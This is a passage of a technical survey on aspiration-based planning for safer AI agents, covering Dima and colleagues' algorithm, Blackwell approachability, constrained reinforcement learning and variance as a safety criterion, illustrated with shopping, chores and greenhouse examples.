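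The tests on these trees always used the target x = (5, …, 5), which is near the middle of the feasible set, and each metric rose by a random amount between 0 and 1 at each of the ten steps. If x were near an edge, few policies would have totals on the far side of it, so the search could take longer. Step 2 also picks a best action at every state, which matters for whether the design really avoids optimization.

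### Where the aspiration set lies

Heitzig showed with a counting argument that a range leaves many policies open, but the number depends on where the range lies. On the first day, the planner chooses probabilities of resting, going to the market and going to the orchard. An expected total of (5, 3) requires, on average, half a day of rest, half a market trip and one orchard trip over the two days. The planner can therefore start with any probabilities that give resting and the market at most 50% each, and make up the difference on the second day. Half of all possible first-day probabilities meet this condition. The table gives the share for other totals.

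| Expected total | Position | First-day probabilities that can lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| (4.67, 3.33) | centre of the feasible set | 67% |
| (5, 3) | left side of the user's rectangle | 50% |
| (5.5, 3) | centre of the rectangle | 27% |
| (5.9, 2.1) | close to a corner of the feasible set | 0.5% |
| (6, 2) | a corner of the feasible set | only the orchard |

For an expected total of (5.9, 2.1), the planner has to go to the orchard with at least 90% probability on each day. Every corner maximizes some weighted score, so a user who asks for a total near a corner gets almost the same behaviour as from a maximizer. A user can do this by accident, for example by demanding a 98% chance of tea when the kettle works 98% of the time. The butler then has to maximize the chance of tea.

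Sometimes the user wants the planner at the edge of the achievable set. To ban overpriced fruit, for example, the user has to ask for the lowest achievable value. Corners aren't always dangerous either. Resting twice is a harmless one, and a policy in the middle can still harm something that no metric records. The planner can also reach a central position by mixing extreme plans, as in the three-way draw. Choosing such a position only makes more moderate policies available.

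If the aspiration set lies entirely outside the feasible set, the planner can report this and stop, or it can move the target. Suppose the user asks for at least seven apples for at most €3. Seven apples cost at least €5, so no policy succeeds. The nearest achievable total is 6.4 apples for €3.20, but if we count money in cents, it becomes about 6.33 apples for 300 cents. The user therefore has to decide how to weigh a missing apple against an extra euro. Moving the target also puts the planner on the boundary of the feasible set, where it has the least freedom. In this example, it would have to shop on both days. Reporting the conflict is safer, especially if one of the limits is meant to prevent harm.

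### When the model is wrong

All these calculations use the planner's model, and the real feasible set may be different. Suppose an orchard trip yields two apples for €1 instead of the three apples in the model. The occupancy measures stay the same, but the map from visits to totals changes, and the true feasible set has corners (0, 0), (8, 8) and (4, 2). The three-way draw and the orchard-first policy each include one orchard trip on average, so both deliver (4, 3) instead of (5, 3) and miss the user's range. In general, the planner misses by the error per visit times the expected number of visits, so small errors can add up over a long run. Aiming for the middle of the aspiration set leaves some room for these errors.

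Errors in the transition probabilities change the polytope of occupancy measures. Suppose the model omits the fact that the planner's bicycle breaks down on half of its market trips, forcing the planner to rest the next day. The true feasible set is then a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (6, 6), (7, 5) and (6, 2). The user's whole rectangle is still achievable, but the three-way draw now averages only 4.5 apples for €2.50. The orchard-first policy still delivers (5, 3), because it never goes to the market on the first day. Model errors can therefore affect two policies differently even if the model gives them the same expected total.

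Grand-Clément describes robust MDPs, in which the planner considers a set of possible transition probabilities and plans for the worst of them. Occupancy measures are much less useful for robust MDPs, because each model in the set has its own polytope. A robust version of the aspiration-based planner would need a policy whose expected total stays within the user's limits under every model. The orchard-first policy meets this condition if only the bicycle is uncertain, but not if the orchard may yield only two apples.

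## Keeping the goal reachable from step to step

Once the planner knows that a task is achievable, Dima and colleagues make it choose anew at every step and adjust its target to what has happened so far. It could instead draw one of its reference policies at random and follow it to the end, which would give the correct expected total if the probabilities were right. But the reference policies tend to be extreme, like going to the market every day, and no safety criterion could influence what happens after the draw.

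In the shopping example, suppose the target is the single point (5.5, 3), the centre of the user's box, and the planner goes to the orchard on the first day. It now has three apples and has spent €1, so (2.5, 2) remains. If it goes to the market with probability m and to the orchard with probability o on the second day, it needs

4m + 3o = 2.5 and 4m + o = 2.

The only solution is to choose the market with probability 43.75%, the orchard with 25% and rest with 31.25%. The full algorithm does the same with sets of acceptable totals, and when the results of actions are uncertain.

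### Passing the target on

Suppose the planner's model includes the bicycle that breaks down on half of all market trips. The planner goes to the market on the first day and aims for an expected total of (5, 4.5). The trip brings (4, 4), so the second day has to add (1, 0.5) on average. The second day can add nothing if the bicycle is broken, so the planner must aim for (2, 1) if it is intact.

The general rule uses the reference policies. The planner writes its target e as a weighted average of the totals it would expect if it took action a and then followed each reference policy. In whichever state s′ comes next, it keeps the same weights w₁, …, w_{d+1} and sets the new target to

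e′ = w₁V¹(s′) + … + w_{d+1}V^{d+1}(s′),

where Vⁱ(s′) is the expected future total of reference policy i from s′. For each policy, the change on the way to s′ plus Vⁱ(s′) averages out to the total expected beforehand, so the new targets average out to e.

An earlier sketch of the algorithm, in *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, sends every point of an aspiration set through this map, which can break the guarantee when there are several metrics. For example, if the set is a horizontal range of totals and two next states are equally likely, the map may tilt the range so that its right end is high in one state and its left end is high in the other. If the planner then picks the high end in both states, the average lies above the original range. Dima and colleagues instead map only the centre of the set, place a copy of the set around the new centre, and shrink the copy if it extends outside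 the new state's reference simplex.

### Choosing the next action

Let E be the set of future totals that the planner currently aims for, and x its centre. The planner then goes through five steps:

1. For each corner of the state's reference simplex, draw a line from x to that corner and list the actions whose own reference simplices touch the line.
2. Pick one candidate from each list, and one free candidate from all available actions.
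3. For each candidate, slide a copy of E into that action's reference simplex, shrinking it no more than necessary. The free candidate's copy slides towards the middle of the simplex and the other copies towards their corners.
4. Find probabilities for the candidates so that the weighted average of their copies lies inside E. Among the solutions, take the one that gives the free candidate the highest probability.
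5. Draw a candidate with these probabilities, carry out its action and remember its copy of E as the new target.

In the shopping example, suppose the reference policies are resting twice, going to the market twice and going to the orchard twice. The reference simplex is then the whole feasible triangle. The free candidate on the first day is the market, which is awkward because a market trip puts the user's limits out of reach. The planner can choose rest or the orchard for the corner (0, 0), the market or the orchard for (8, 8), and only the orchard for (6, 2). Here is one possible selection, with the resulting copies of the box and their probabilities.

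| Candidate | Centre of its copy | Width kept | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market (free) | (6.25, 5.41) | 56% | 35% |
| Rest, towards (0, 0) | (2.75, 1.50) | 50% | 20% |
| Market, towards (8, 8) | (6.75, 5.50) | 50% | 0% |
| Orchard, towards (6, 2) | (5.67, 2.67) | 67% | 45% |

The market's copy lies well above the budget, so the planner balances it with rest and the orchard. With a single metric, the planner only needs to mix the free candidate with one action that has the opposite effect on that metric.

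Safety criteria enter in step 2. Dima and colleagues allow any procedure for picking candidates, including random choice, and the procedure needs no information about the goal because step 4 corrects for whatever it picks. But the correction may give a favoured action a low probability, and if the list has only one entry, as the orchard's does here, there is nothing to choose between.

A criterion that bans actions is riskier than one that disfavours them. Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, proves that restricting a planner to a fixed menu of first actions preserves the whole feasible set exactly when every corner can still be reached after some action on the menu. If the planner may not go to the orchard on the first day, it loses the corner (6, 2) and three quarters of the user's box, including the centre. Checking a menu is tractable for a fixed number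 of metrics, but with two or more metrics, finding the smallest menu that loses nothing is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. In Dima and colleagues' planner, each list in step 1 always contains the action that the corresponding reference policy would take, so a simple precaution is to exempt those actions from any ban, which ensures that no list is left empty.

### Why the expected total stays inside the set

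The proof works backwards from the end of the run, where the only possible future total is zero. The inductive assumption is that, from each next state s, the planner's expected future total lies in E′ₛ, the set it passes on to s.

Now take one step back, to the moment after the planner has chosen action a with target set Eₐ. Each E′ₛ is a copy of Eₐ, possibly shrunk, around a new centre. Together with the changes on the way, the new centres average out to the centre of Eₐ. The deviations from these centres are all deviations that Eₐ allows, and since Eₐ is convex, so is their average. The expected total after choosing a therefore lies in Eₐ. Averaging over the candidates keeps it in E, because step 4 requires

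p₀E₀ + p₁E₁ + … + p_{d+1}E_{d+1} ⊆ E,

where Eᵢ is the copy belonging to candidate i. Repeating the argument back to the first state shows that the expected total of the whole run lies in the set the planner started with.

Step 4 must also have a solution. The centre x lies inside the reference simplex, so it is a weighted average of the corners, and some mixture of pulls towards the corners cancels out. The planner can give the free candidate probability zero and use that mixture. The guarantee therefore holds whichever candidates score best on the safety criteria, as long as the model is right.

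### Freedom now and freedom later

Every copy has the same shape as E, so the condition in step 4 has a simple form. Let zᵢ be the distance and direction by which copy i has moved, rᵢ the fraction of its width that it keeps, and r̄ the average of these fractions, weighted by the candidates' probabilities. The average of the copies lies inside E exactly when

p₀z₀ + p₁z₁ + … + p_{d+1}z_{d+1} ∈ (1 − r̄)(E − x),

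where E − x is the set moved so that its centre is at zero. In the table, the copies keep 60% of their width on average, so the average target can move only 40% of the way from the centre to the edge of the box. If the planner shrank every copy to a point, the average could move anywhere in the box, and the market's probability would rise from 35% to 77%. But the planner would then have an exact target on the second day, and only one set of probabilities would meet it.

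To control this trade-off, Dima and colleagues add a shrinking schedule, which sets the largest fraction r_max of the width that a copy may keep. Their example is

r_max = (1 − 1/T)^(1/d),

where T is the number of steps that remain. With ten steps to go, the volume of the set falls to at most 90% of its original size after the first step, then to 80%, and so on until only a point remains. This spreads the freedom evenly over the run. A schedule that shrinks the set quickly suits a task in which the early actions are the dangerous ones, since it lets the safety criteria have their way more often at the start.

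Shrinking can discard much of the set. If the free candidate on the first day is the orchard and the box shrinks in place until it fits the orchard's feasible set, it keeps a third of its width and so a ninth of its area. Dima and colleagues describe a variant that instead clips the set, cutting off only the part that sticks out. In this example, clipping would remove one corner of the box and keep three quarters of the area. They expect clipping to be slower, because it changes the shape of the set and can add d + 1 new sides at every step, and the number of corners may grow very large.

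They also illustrate the schedule with a single run on a five-by-five grid. Each square has two random numbers, which the planner adds to its totals when it moves to that square or stays there. Over ten steps, the target set shrank smoothly to a point inside the original set. The point could have ended up elsewhere, because the shifts of the copies cancel out only on average over many runs. They released the Python code as *Code for ADT2024 paper* (2024).

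### Expected totals and what a run delivers

The orchard-first policy shows how far a single run can miss. Its expected total is exactly (5.5, 3), the best-protected point in the box, and these are its possible results:

| Second day | Probability | Total | Acceptable on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 43.75% | 7 apples for €5 | no, too many and too expensive |
| Orchard | 25% | 6 apples for €2 | yes |
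| Rest | 31.25% | 3 apples for €1 | no, too few |

So only a quarter of runs end inside the box, even though the planner meets the guarantee's requirements. This may not matter much for a weekly errand, because surpluses and shortages partly cancel out if the apples don't spoil. But if a planner books one operation or evacuates one building, there are no other runs to offset a miss.

Part of the problem is that the planner aimed for a point. If it instead keeps the box that shrank to a third of its width, and the orchard is again the free candidate on the second day, step 4 raises the orchard's probability from 25% to 50%. The market gets 29%, rest gets 21%, and half of all runs end inside the box. The orchard's copy in the earlier table works even better because it touches the corner (6, 2). A planner that drew this copy on the first day could go to the orchard again with certainty, and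 its run would always be acceptable.

The same guarantee covers policies that succeed in 25%, 50% or 100% of runs. To get the policy that always succeeds, the user can add an event metric for ending inside the box and require a high probability for it, which rules out almost everything except going to the orchard twice. Without that metric, the choice of policy depends on whether the safety criteria favour low variance.

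### How a one-sided goal becomes two-sided

A user who asks for at least a certain amount sets no upper limit, but the algorithm can create one along the way. Suppose only apples count, the orchard is closed, and the bicycle again breaks down on half of the market trips. The highest achievable expected total is six apples, with four on the first day and four more on the second day in half of the runs. The user wants at least five, so the aspiration set runs from 5 to 6.

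After a market trip, the expected total can be anywhere from 4 to 6. The centre of the user's range, 5.5, is three quarters of the way up. If the bicycle survives, the planner can still get between zero and four apples, so the new centre is 3, three quarters of the way from zero to four. The range stays one apple wide, so the new target is 2.5 to 3.5. The planner therefore goes to the market again with a probability between 62.5% and 87.5%, although the user would be happy if it always went.

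Dima and colleagues consider this an advantage of the algorithm, because a planner that starts as a satisficer ends up avoiding the maximum in more situations than a satisficer would. The shrinking schedule has the same effect, since it narrows the range from both ends.

For some goals the new upper limit does harm. Suppose the butler whose kettle works 98% of the time is asked for tea with a probability of at least 95%. With two steps left, the schedule halves the range from 95–98% to 95.75–97.25%. If the kettle then works, the butler's new target is a success rate between 97.7% and 99.2%, so it has to spoil at least 0.8% of the cups on purpose, although nobody asked it to. With a single metric, the planner can avoid this by sending both ends of the range through the map instead of just the centre. In the apple example, the second-day target then becomes 2 to 4, which again includes the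 maximum. Dima and colleagues mention this method for another purpose, to make the planner behave like a quantilizer. It only helps if the schedule doesn't also shrink the range, and it isn't available with several metrics because of the tilting described above.

### The cost of each step

Dima and colleagues bound the computing time by counting the linear programs the planner solves. If the aspiration set is a simplex, choosing an action takes time of order d⁴·|A|·L, where d is the number of metrics, |A| the number of actions and L a measure of numerical precision. Passing the set on to the next state takes time of order d³·L. Neither time depends on the number of states, because the planner has already calculated the reference policies' totals. Calculating those totals takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions for each policy the planner tries.

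For other shapes, the bound for choosing an action is

([k_v^1.5 · d^2.5 · |A|] + [(k_v · k_c)^1.5 · d]) · L,

where k_v is the number of corners of the aspiration set and k_c the number of limits that define it. A box with d metrics has only 2d limits but 2^d corners, which means 1,024 corners for ten metrics and over a million for twenty. Boxes are what most users would write down, so the paper's summary, that the cost is polynomial in the number of metrics, doesn't hold for them under this bound. The shrinking version can probably escape the problem. All its copies have the same shape, so the planner can check the condition on the average shift with one inequality for each limit. And to see whether a box fits behind a sloping side, it only has to test the corner that reaches furthest in that direction.

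Safety criteria that look ahead depend on how likely the planner is to take each action later. The five steps only draw candidates and don't calculate these probabilities. Calculating them by going through every combination of candidates would take up to |A|^(d+2) linear programs, or 10,000 for ten actions and two metrics. Dima and colleagues avoid this by averaging the copies of E over all the actions that might be picked for each direction. One linear program then gives the probabilities of all actions in the current state.

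### What the guarantee assumes

The planner needs the correct transition probabilities, because with wrong ones it passes on the wrong targets and misses its goal on average. Planning for several possible models at once is harder. Grand-Clément shows this by listing the expected return that a policy would achieve under each model. If the models have different transition probabilities, the set of achievable lists is always convex when policies may use memory, but may not be convex otherwise. Dima and colleagues' planner has memory because it stores its current target, but its reference totals come from a single model, so it would need a new way of passing on targets to handle several.

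The planner might instead learn the reference totals by trial and error. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a report on an early internship project, describes a learning agent with an exact target for one metric. The agent showed promising results on multi-armed bandits, which are repeated choices among a few options with no changing state, but fell short in more complex environments. Dima and colleagues report more encouraging preliminary experiments, also with one metric. A learned version would meet its target only as accurately as it had learned the totals, and nobody has yet shown that it works with several metrics.

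The planner must also observe which state it has reached. If it can't detect whether the bicycle is broken, it can't determine whether to aim for (2, 1) or (0, 0).

The reference simplices must also have full dimension. If the market were the only shop, every apple would cost €1 and all totals would lie on one line, so the reference triangle would collapse onto that line. The weights that the planner passes from state to state would then no longer be unique. Dima and colleagues expect such collapses to be rare when there are enough actions with varied consequences. In the shopping example, one happens on the last day, when each action has only one possible total, but by then the planner has no target left to pass on.

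Finally, no state may repeat. Including the time in each state ensures this but requires a separate copy of every state for every time step. A task without a deadline has no last step from which to work backwards.

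## Steering long-run averages into a target set

The planner described so far has a model of its environment and one run in which to fulfil its goal. But many tasks go on indefinitely, and some environments are unknown or contain an opponent. A planner can then track its average result and correct it whenever the average leaves the acceptable range. In 1956 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when such corrections succeed.

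### Two chores and a running average

Suppose a butler does one chore a day, either cleaning the kitchen or weeding the garden. A day of cleaning counts as (1, 0) and a day of weeding as (0, 1), so the average gives the share of days spent on each chore. The user wants both shares to be at least 0.4.

If the butler cleans on the first day, the average is (1, 0). The nearest acceptable point, called the projection onto the target set, is (1, 0.4). The average has to move towards more weeding, so the butler must weed on the second day. This brings the average to (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the set, so the butler may do either chore on the third day.

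A secondary safety criterion can act on these free days. Suppose weeding disturbs nesting birds, so the criterion always favours cleaning.

| Day | Allowed | Choice | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | either | clean | (1, 0) |
| 2 | weeding | weed | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | either | clean | (0.67, 0.33) |
| 4 | weeding | weed | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 5 | either | clean | (0.6, 0.4) |

The same five choices then repeat forever, so the butler cleans on 60% of days, the largest share the user's limits allow. It always follows the criterion on free days, so its long-run average matches that of a planner that maximizes the criterion within those limits. If it tossed a coin on free days instead, the average would settle at (0.5, 0.5).

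### The half-space condition

In the general problem, the planner chooses an action a in each round, possibly at random, and the environment chooses b. Together they produce a vector of results f(a, b). A target set S is approachable if the planner has a strategy that brings the distance between the average result and S down to zero in the long run, whatever the environment does. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026), in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, state Blackwell's theorem for closed convex sets (closed means that the set includes its own boundary). S is approachable exactly when, for every direction u, the planner has an action a such that

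⟨u, f(a, b)⟩ ≤ σ_S(u) for every b.

Here ⟨u, x⟩ measures how far a point x lies in direction u, and σ_S(u) is the furthest that any point of S lies in that direction. The points within this limit form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary that touches S. For each such half-space, the planner therefore needs an action that is sure to land in it, but it doesn't need any action that is sure to land in S.

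For the chores, the condition requires that, for any weighting of the two shares, one chore guarantees a weighted result of at least 0.4. Suppose bad conditions can reduce the value of a day's work from 1 to v. With equal weights, either chore guarantees only v/2, so the target is approachable if v is at least 0.8. If v is 0.7, the target is not approachable, and permanent bad conditions would hold an evenly divided effort to (0.35, 0.35).

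Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, give an equivalent condition: for every choice the environment could make, the planner would have an acceptable reply if it knew that choice in advance. In their example, the planner picks a number x between 0 and 1, the environment picks y, and the two should be equal. A butler might, for instance, have to brew x litres of tea before the guests decide to drink y litres. No fixed amount is always right. But if the butler brews each day what the guests drank the day before, the totals over T days differ by at most one litre, so the daily averages differ by at most 1/T litres.

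Blackwell's strategy works for every approachable convex set. Let x̄ be the average so far and p its projection onto S. If x̄ is outside S, the planner picks an action that guarantees that the next result x satisfies

⟨x̄ − p, x − p⟩ ≤ 0,

which means that x lands on the same side as S of the boundary through p. If x̄ is inside S, the planner may do anything.

A short calculation shows how quickly this works. If d_t is the distance from the average to S after t rounds, then

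t²d_t² ≤ (t − 1)²d_{t−1}² + 2(t − 1)⟨x̄ − p, x − p⟩ + |x − p|².

The strategy keeps the middle term at or below zero. If |x − p| is never more than D, each round adds at most D² to the right-hand side, so T²d_T² is at most T·D² and d_T is at most D/√T. Lee and colleagues give the bound as 2L/√T, where L is the length of the longest possible result vector. For the chores, their bound is 0.2 after 100 days and 0.02 after 10,000. When nothing interferes, the butler does much better than this worst case. One corrective day is always enough, so after t days neither share is more than 0.4/t too low.

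### Environments with states

In an MDP, today's action also affects what the planner can do tomorrow. *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2004) handles this by having the planner check its average only when the environment returns to a fixed reference state, such as the butler being at its charging station. Until the next return, the planner follows a policy that steers the average back if it is outside the target set, and may act arbitrarily otherwise. The half-space condition now applies to the expected result of a whole cycle divided by the cycle's expected length.

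The proof assumes that the environment keeps returning to the reference state whatever the planner and its opponent do, which rules out irreversible harm. A butler that can burn down the kitchen doesn't meet this assumption, and it would be reckless to act arbitrarily whenever the average is in the target set.

If the model is unknown, the planner can learn to steer through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Mannor and Shimkin choose a finite list of directions and run a separate learning algorithm for each one, rewarding it for results in that direction. The number of directions needed for a given accuracy can grow exponentially with the number of metrics, but a simulated greenhouse with limits on temperature and humidity needed only nine. An opponent tried to drive the average away from the target set, but the planner kept it close, mostly on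 the edge. This is expected because the strategy stops correcting once the average is acceptable, so a user who wants a safety margin should specify a smaller set.

A planner with a known model and no opponent doesn't need to steer. A fixed policy that randomizes in each state can produce any achievable long-run average, for the same reason that occupancy measures describe all achievable totals of a single run.

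Checking the average at a reference state also fails when states are continuous, because a quantity such as a room's temperature has zero probability of returning to exactly the same value. In *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu instead wait for the state to return to a region after a minimum number of steps. They also replace the separate learners with a single actor-critic, in which one component adjusts the policy and another estimates how well it performs. They prove that the long-run distance from the target set is at most the sum of four errors, which come from imperfect learning, the limited range of policies the learner can represent, delay in updating the direction, and differences between the start and end of a cycle.

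The method was tested on a simulated 50 m² room with adversarial weather and occupancy. The target limited the average violations of a temperature band and a humidity band, and the average energy cost. These are the results after 180 simulated days, averaged over 12 runs.

| Method | Temperature violation (K) | Humidity violation | Cost (€/h) | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | at most 0.5 | at most 0.03 | at most 0.20 | 0 |
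| Misra and colleagues | 0.524 | 0.029 | 0.207 | 0.064 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.612 | 0.020 | 0.195 | 0.116 |
| Mannor and Shimkin, 15 learners | 0.658 | 0.036 | 0.209 | 0.209 |
| Maximal comfort within the other limits | 0.804 | 0.012 | 0.201 | 0.316 |
| Thermostat | 0.003 | 0.190 | 0.115 | 3.208 |

The new method came closest, but its average comfort and cost were still slightly outside the limits. The ranking also depends on units. The thermostat did best on both temperature and cost, and its large distance from the target comes entirely from humidity, which the researchers multiplied by 20 before measuring distances. In another test, they changed the target on day 120 and restarted the averages. The learner's averages moved towards the new set without anyone retuning its weights, but levelled off before reaching it.

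### The link with regret

Approachability is closely related to regret minimization, in which the planner does try to optimize. Regret is the difference between the total loss from a series of decisions and the loss from repeating the best single decision throughout. A no-regret algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink to zero. Abernethy and colleagues prove that any algorithm for approachability can be efficiently converted into a no-regret algorithm, and vice versa.

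To get low regret from Blackwell's strategy, the planner records one regret for each alternative action and aims for the set in which none of them is positive. The strategy then becomes regret matching, in which the planner chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. If the average regret is 0.3 for not having cleaned and 0.1 for not having weeded, the butler cleans with probability 75%. A no-regret algorithm can also be used to steer the average into a target set. The algorithm outputs directions in which the average may be too far out, and for each one the planner chooses an action that satisfies the half-space condition. The distance from the target set shrinks as the algorithm's regret shrinks.

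Because of this equivalence, a planner that uses Blackwell's strategy can still be a maximizer. *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Peng and Zhu, 2020) uses regret matching to build a learning algorithm that converges to the policy with the highest reward. Whether a planner aims for a maximum depends on the target set and on how the planner chooses among the options within that set.

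### Learning a policy under convex constraints

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) applies the link with regret to tasks that resemble the single runs of earlier sections. The learner looks for a policy whose expected totals, with later steps counting for less, lie in a convex target set. In each training round, a no-regret algorithm picks a direction in which to penalize the totals, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy that does well under that penalty. If the target is achievable, this policy does not have to maximize the reward, because a reward that reaches a threshold is enough.

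After T training rounds, the learner keeps all T policies and draws one of them at random at the start of each run. The distance from this mixture's expected total to the target set is at most a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus a fixed allowance for errors in learning and measurement.

In their test, a simulated Mars rover had to cross a grid without hitting rocks, and 5% of the time a random action replaced the one it chose. The target set limited the probability of a crash to 0.2 and set a minimum for a reward that fell with every step. In one version, the rover also had to spread its visits over part of the grid, keeping their distribution within a set distance of uniform. Both versions met the crash limit after about 8,000 steps of experience, with a reward similar to that of an existing method that maximizes reward under the same limit. The existing method can't handle the condition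 on visits because it accepts only separate limits on individual quantities. A user could add some safety criteria to the target set in the same way, as limits instead of scores to improve.

As with Dima and colleagues' planner, the guarantee covers the expected result of a run, so a mixture in which one policy in five always crashes and the others never do would satisfy the crash limit. Once the rover has drawn the policy that crashes, nothing in the method makes it switch to another.

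### Targets that are out of reach

Blackwell's condition requires the planner to be ready for the worst environment, which may never occur. *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (Marinov, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that do better when the environment is less hostile than it could be. The designer specifies an ideal reply to each choice the environment could make. If the environment's choices stay within a smaller convex set, the average approaches the results of the ideal replies to those choices, even though the planner doesn't know the smaller set in advance.

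For example, the target for the chores is unapproachable if bad conditions can reduce the value of a day's work to 0.7. But if the value never actually falls below 0.8, an opportunistic butler still reaches the target, though usually more slowly. Marinov and colleagues' efficient general algorithm has an error that shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at Blackwell's rate. They recover Blackwell's rate when the environment's choice can be described by at most two numbers, as it can here.

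The planner may also be unable to compute the best action, for instance when each round poses a hard routing problem. Garber and Massalha (2025), in *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms*, assume that the planner can only find actions whose cost is within a factor α of the lowest possible. They show that the original target may then be out of reach, and that multiplying it by α doesn't always help. For example, if the target is the point (1, 1) and the approximation always yields (α, 1), the planner reaches neither (1, 1) nor (α, α).

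They therefore enlarge the target to include every point that is no higher in any coordinate than α times some acceptable point. The planner can approach this larger set at the usual 1/√T rate. This suits quantities for which less is always better, but it removes the lower limits from an aspiration set. With α = 1.1, a target range of 100 to 150 ml of tea becomes anything from 0 to 165 ml.

### Good averages and bad rounds

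A long-run average can be acceptable even if every round is unacceptable. Mannor and Shimkin describe a room with a heater that always overshoots the desired temperature range and a cooler that always undershoots it. By alternating between them, a controller can keep the average temperature in the range even though the room is never comfortable. In a greenhouse, these swings could freeze or scorch the plants while the average stayed within the range.

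They suggest counting such violations with an extra metric and requiring its average to approach zero. In their example this target is unapproachable, since both devices violate the range every time. Even where the target can be met, violations need not stop. A planner that fails in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on without end has failed 100 times after 10,000 rounds, and its failure rate tends to zero.

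The strategy also compensates for past deviations. Suppose the greenhouse should average between 19 and 21°C, but a fault keeps it at 5°C for the first ten days. If the heater produces 26°C, the controller has to run it for 20 days to bring the average up to 19°C, so the plants suffer from the cold and then from the heat. Compensation makes sense for a budget, where later savings offset earlier overspending, but not for harm that later rounds can't undo.

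Early good luck can be more dangerous, because it builds up credit. If a user accepts accidents in at most 1% of rounds, then after 10,000 rounds without one, the planner could cause 101 accidents in a row before the average left the target set. Blackwell's strategy would allow all of them, so only the secondary criteria could prevent them. Averaging over a recent window, which Mannor and Shimkin propose for future work, would limit both the credit and the compensation, since old rounds would stop counting.

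Dima and colleagues' planner doesn't make up for luck in this way. If a shopping trip happens to bring back fewer apples than expected, the planner doesn't buy extra ones later. Luck evens out when the task repeats every week, but errors in the model don't. If the orchard always yields fewer apples than the model predicts, the planner keeps falling short. A planner that steers by its observed average would correct the shortage, provided the target is still approachable.

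## Keeping outcomes predictable: variance as a safety criterion

A policy can meet the user's limits on average and still miss them on most runs, as the orchard-first policy does when it aims for the centre of the user's box. To avoid this, the planner can prefer actions that lead to similar totals on every run. The usual measure of this spread is variance, the average squared distance between a run's total and the expected total. With several metrics, the planner can add up their variances.

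Low variance makes large misses rare, even ones the user never thought to describe. If the number of apples has a variance of 0.25, for example, a run can miss the expected number by five or more at most 1% of the time. An event metric protects only against events the user has listed. But a predictable outcome can still be bad. A butler that causes a flood of the same size every time has no variance in volume, so the criterion is useful only together with limits on what is acceptable.

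### Computing the variance of a policy

Dima and colleagues compute the variance by working backwards from the end of the run, as they do for expected totals. If M is the expected squared length of the vector of future totals, then

M(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ( |f|² + 2 f · V(s′) + M(s′) ),

variance = M(s, a) − |Q(s, a)|².

As before, f is the change in the metrics, but V(s′) and Q(s, a) are now the expected future totals under the planner's own policy. M(s′) is the average of M over the actions the planner may take in s′. For the orchard-first policy with target (5.5, 3), the first trip adds f = (3, 1), and the second day adds (2.5, 2) on average with M = 16.5. Before the trip, M is therefore 10 + 19 + 16.5 = 45.5. Subtracting the squared length of (5.5, 3), which is 39.25, leaves a variance of 6.25, with 3 from apples and 3.25 from euros.

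Since this calculation depends on all later actions, Dima and colleagues also suggest a one-step substitute that takes less computation. It favors actions whose target sets are close to the planner's current one in Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

The substitute is easiest to judge when every target is a single point. The planner's forecast of its final total is then what it has collected so far plus its target for the rest of the run. This forecast changes when the planner draws an action and again when the environment responds. The changes average out to zero, and the variance of the final total is the sum of their expected squares.

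The shopper that goes to the market first and aims for (5, 4.5) has a bicycle that breaks down half the time. The forecast moves to (6, 5) if the bicycle doesn't break down and to (4, 4) if it does, which contributes 1.25 to the variance. The planner's random choice on the second day adds another 2, for a total of 3.25. The one-step substitute measures only the next move that the planner itself causes, which is how far the action's target deviates from the current one.

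The substitute can be misleading. When the shopper aims for (5.5, 3), going to the orchard first leaves the forecast unchanged, so the substitute gives this choice a perfect rating, but the policy's total variance is 6.25. Under a steadier policy with the same expected total, the shopper goes to the orchard first with a probability of only 68.75%, and otherwise rests and then goes to the market. This policy's average squared deviation on the first day is about 1.5, but its total variance is only 2.5.

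### Why the steadiest policy is hard to find

Finding the policy with the lowest variance is harder than computing the variance of a given policy. Ordinary planning relies on the rule that the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the planner got there. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) shows that this rule fails for variance. In one example, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the planner then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. To get the same total every time, it must choose 1 if the first reward was 0, and 0 if the first was 1. A planner that tries to keep variance low may therefore give up gains, or even seek losses, after a run of good luck.

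Mannor and Tsitsiklis also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has zero variance, so no fast general method is known. In their construction, half the time the run ends at once with a total of 0. Otherwise, the planner passes through a series of states and must add each state's number to the total or subtract it. The variance is zero only if the numbers cancel out. This is easy for 3, 5 and 8, since 3 + 5 − 8 = 0, but very hard for a long list of large numbers. When the amounts are small whole numbers, a program can track every possible running total and solve the problem exactly. If the policy cannot depend on the running total, the problem is hard even with small numbers.

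Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, offer a practical method for rewards that add up over a fixed number of steps. They want a high mean and a low variance. Their algorithm starts from a guess m at the mean and penalizes the squared distance between the total and m. If the state includes the running total, this is an ordinary planning problem. The algorithm then replaces m with the mean of the policy it has found, and repeats. This works because

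expected (total − m)² = variance + (expected total − m)²,

so the penalty equals the variance once the guess is right. Xia and Yu prove that the algorithm reaches a local optimum in finitely many rounds. In their numerical tests it always found the global optimum for investment portfolios and for the control of queues, but only local optima for managing an inventory.

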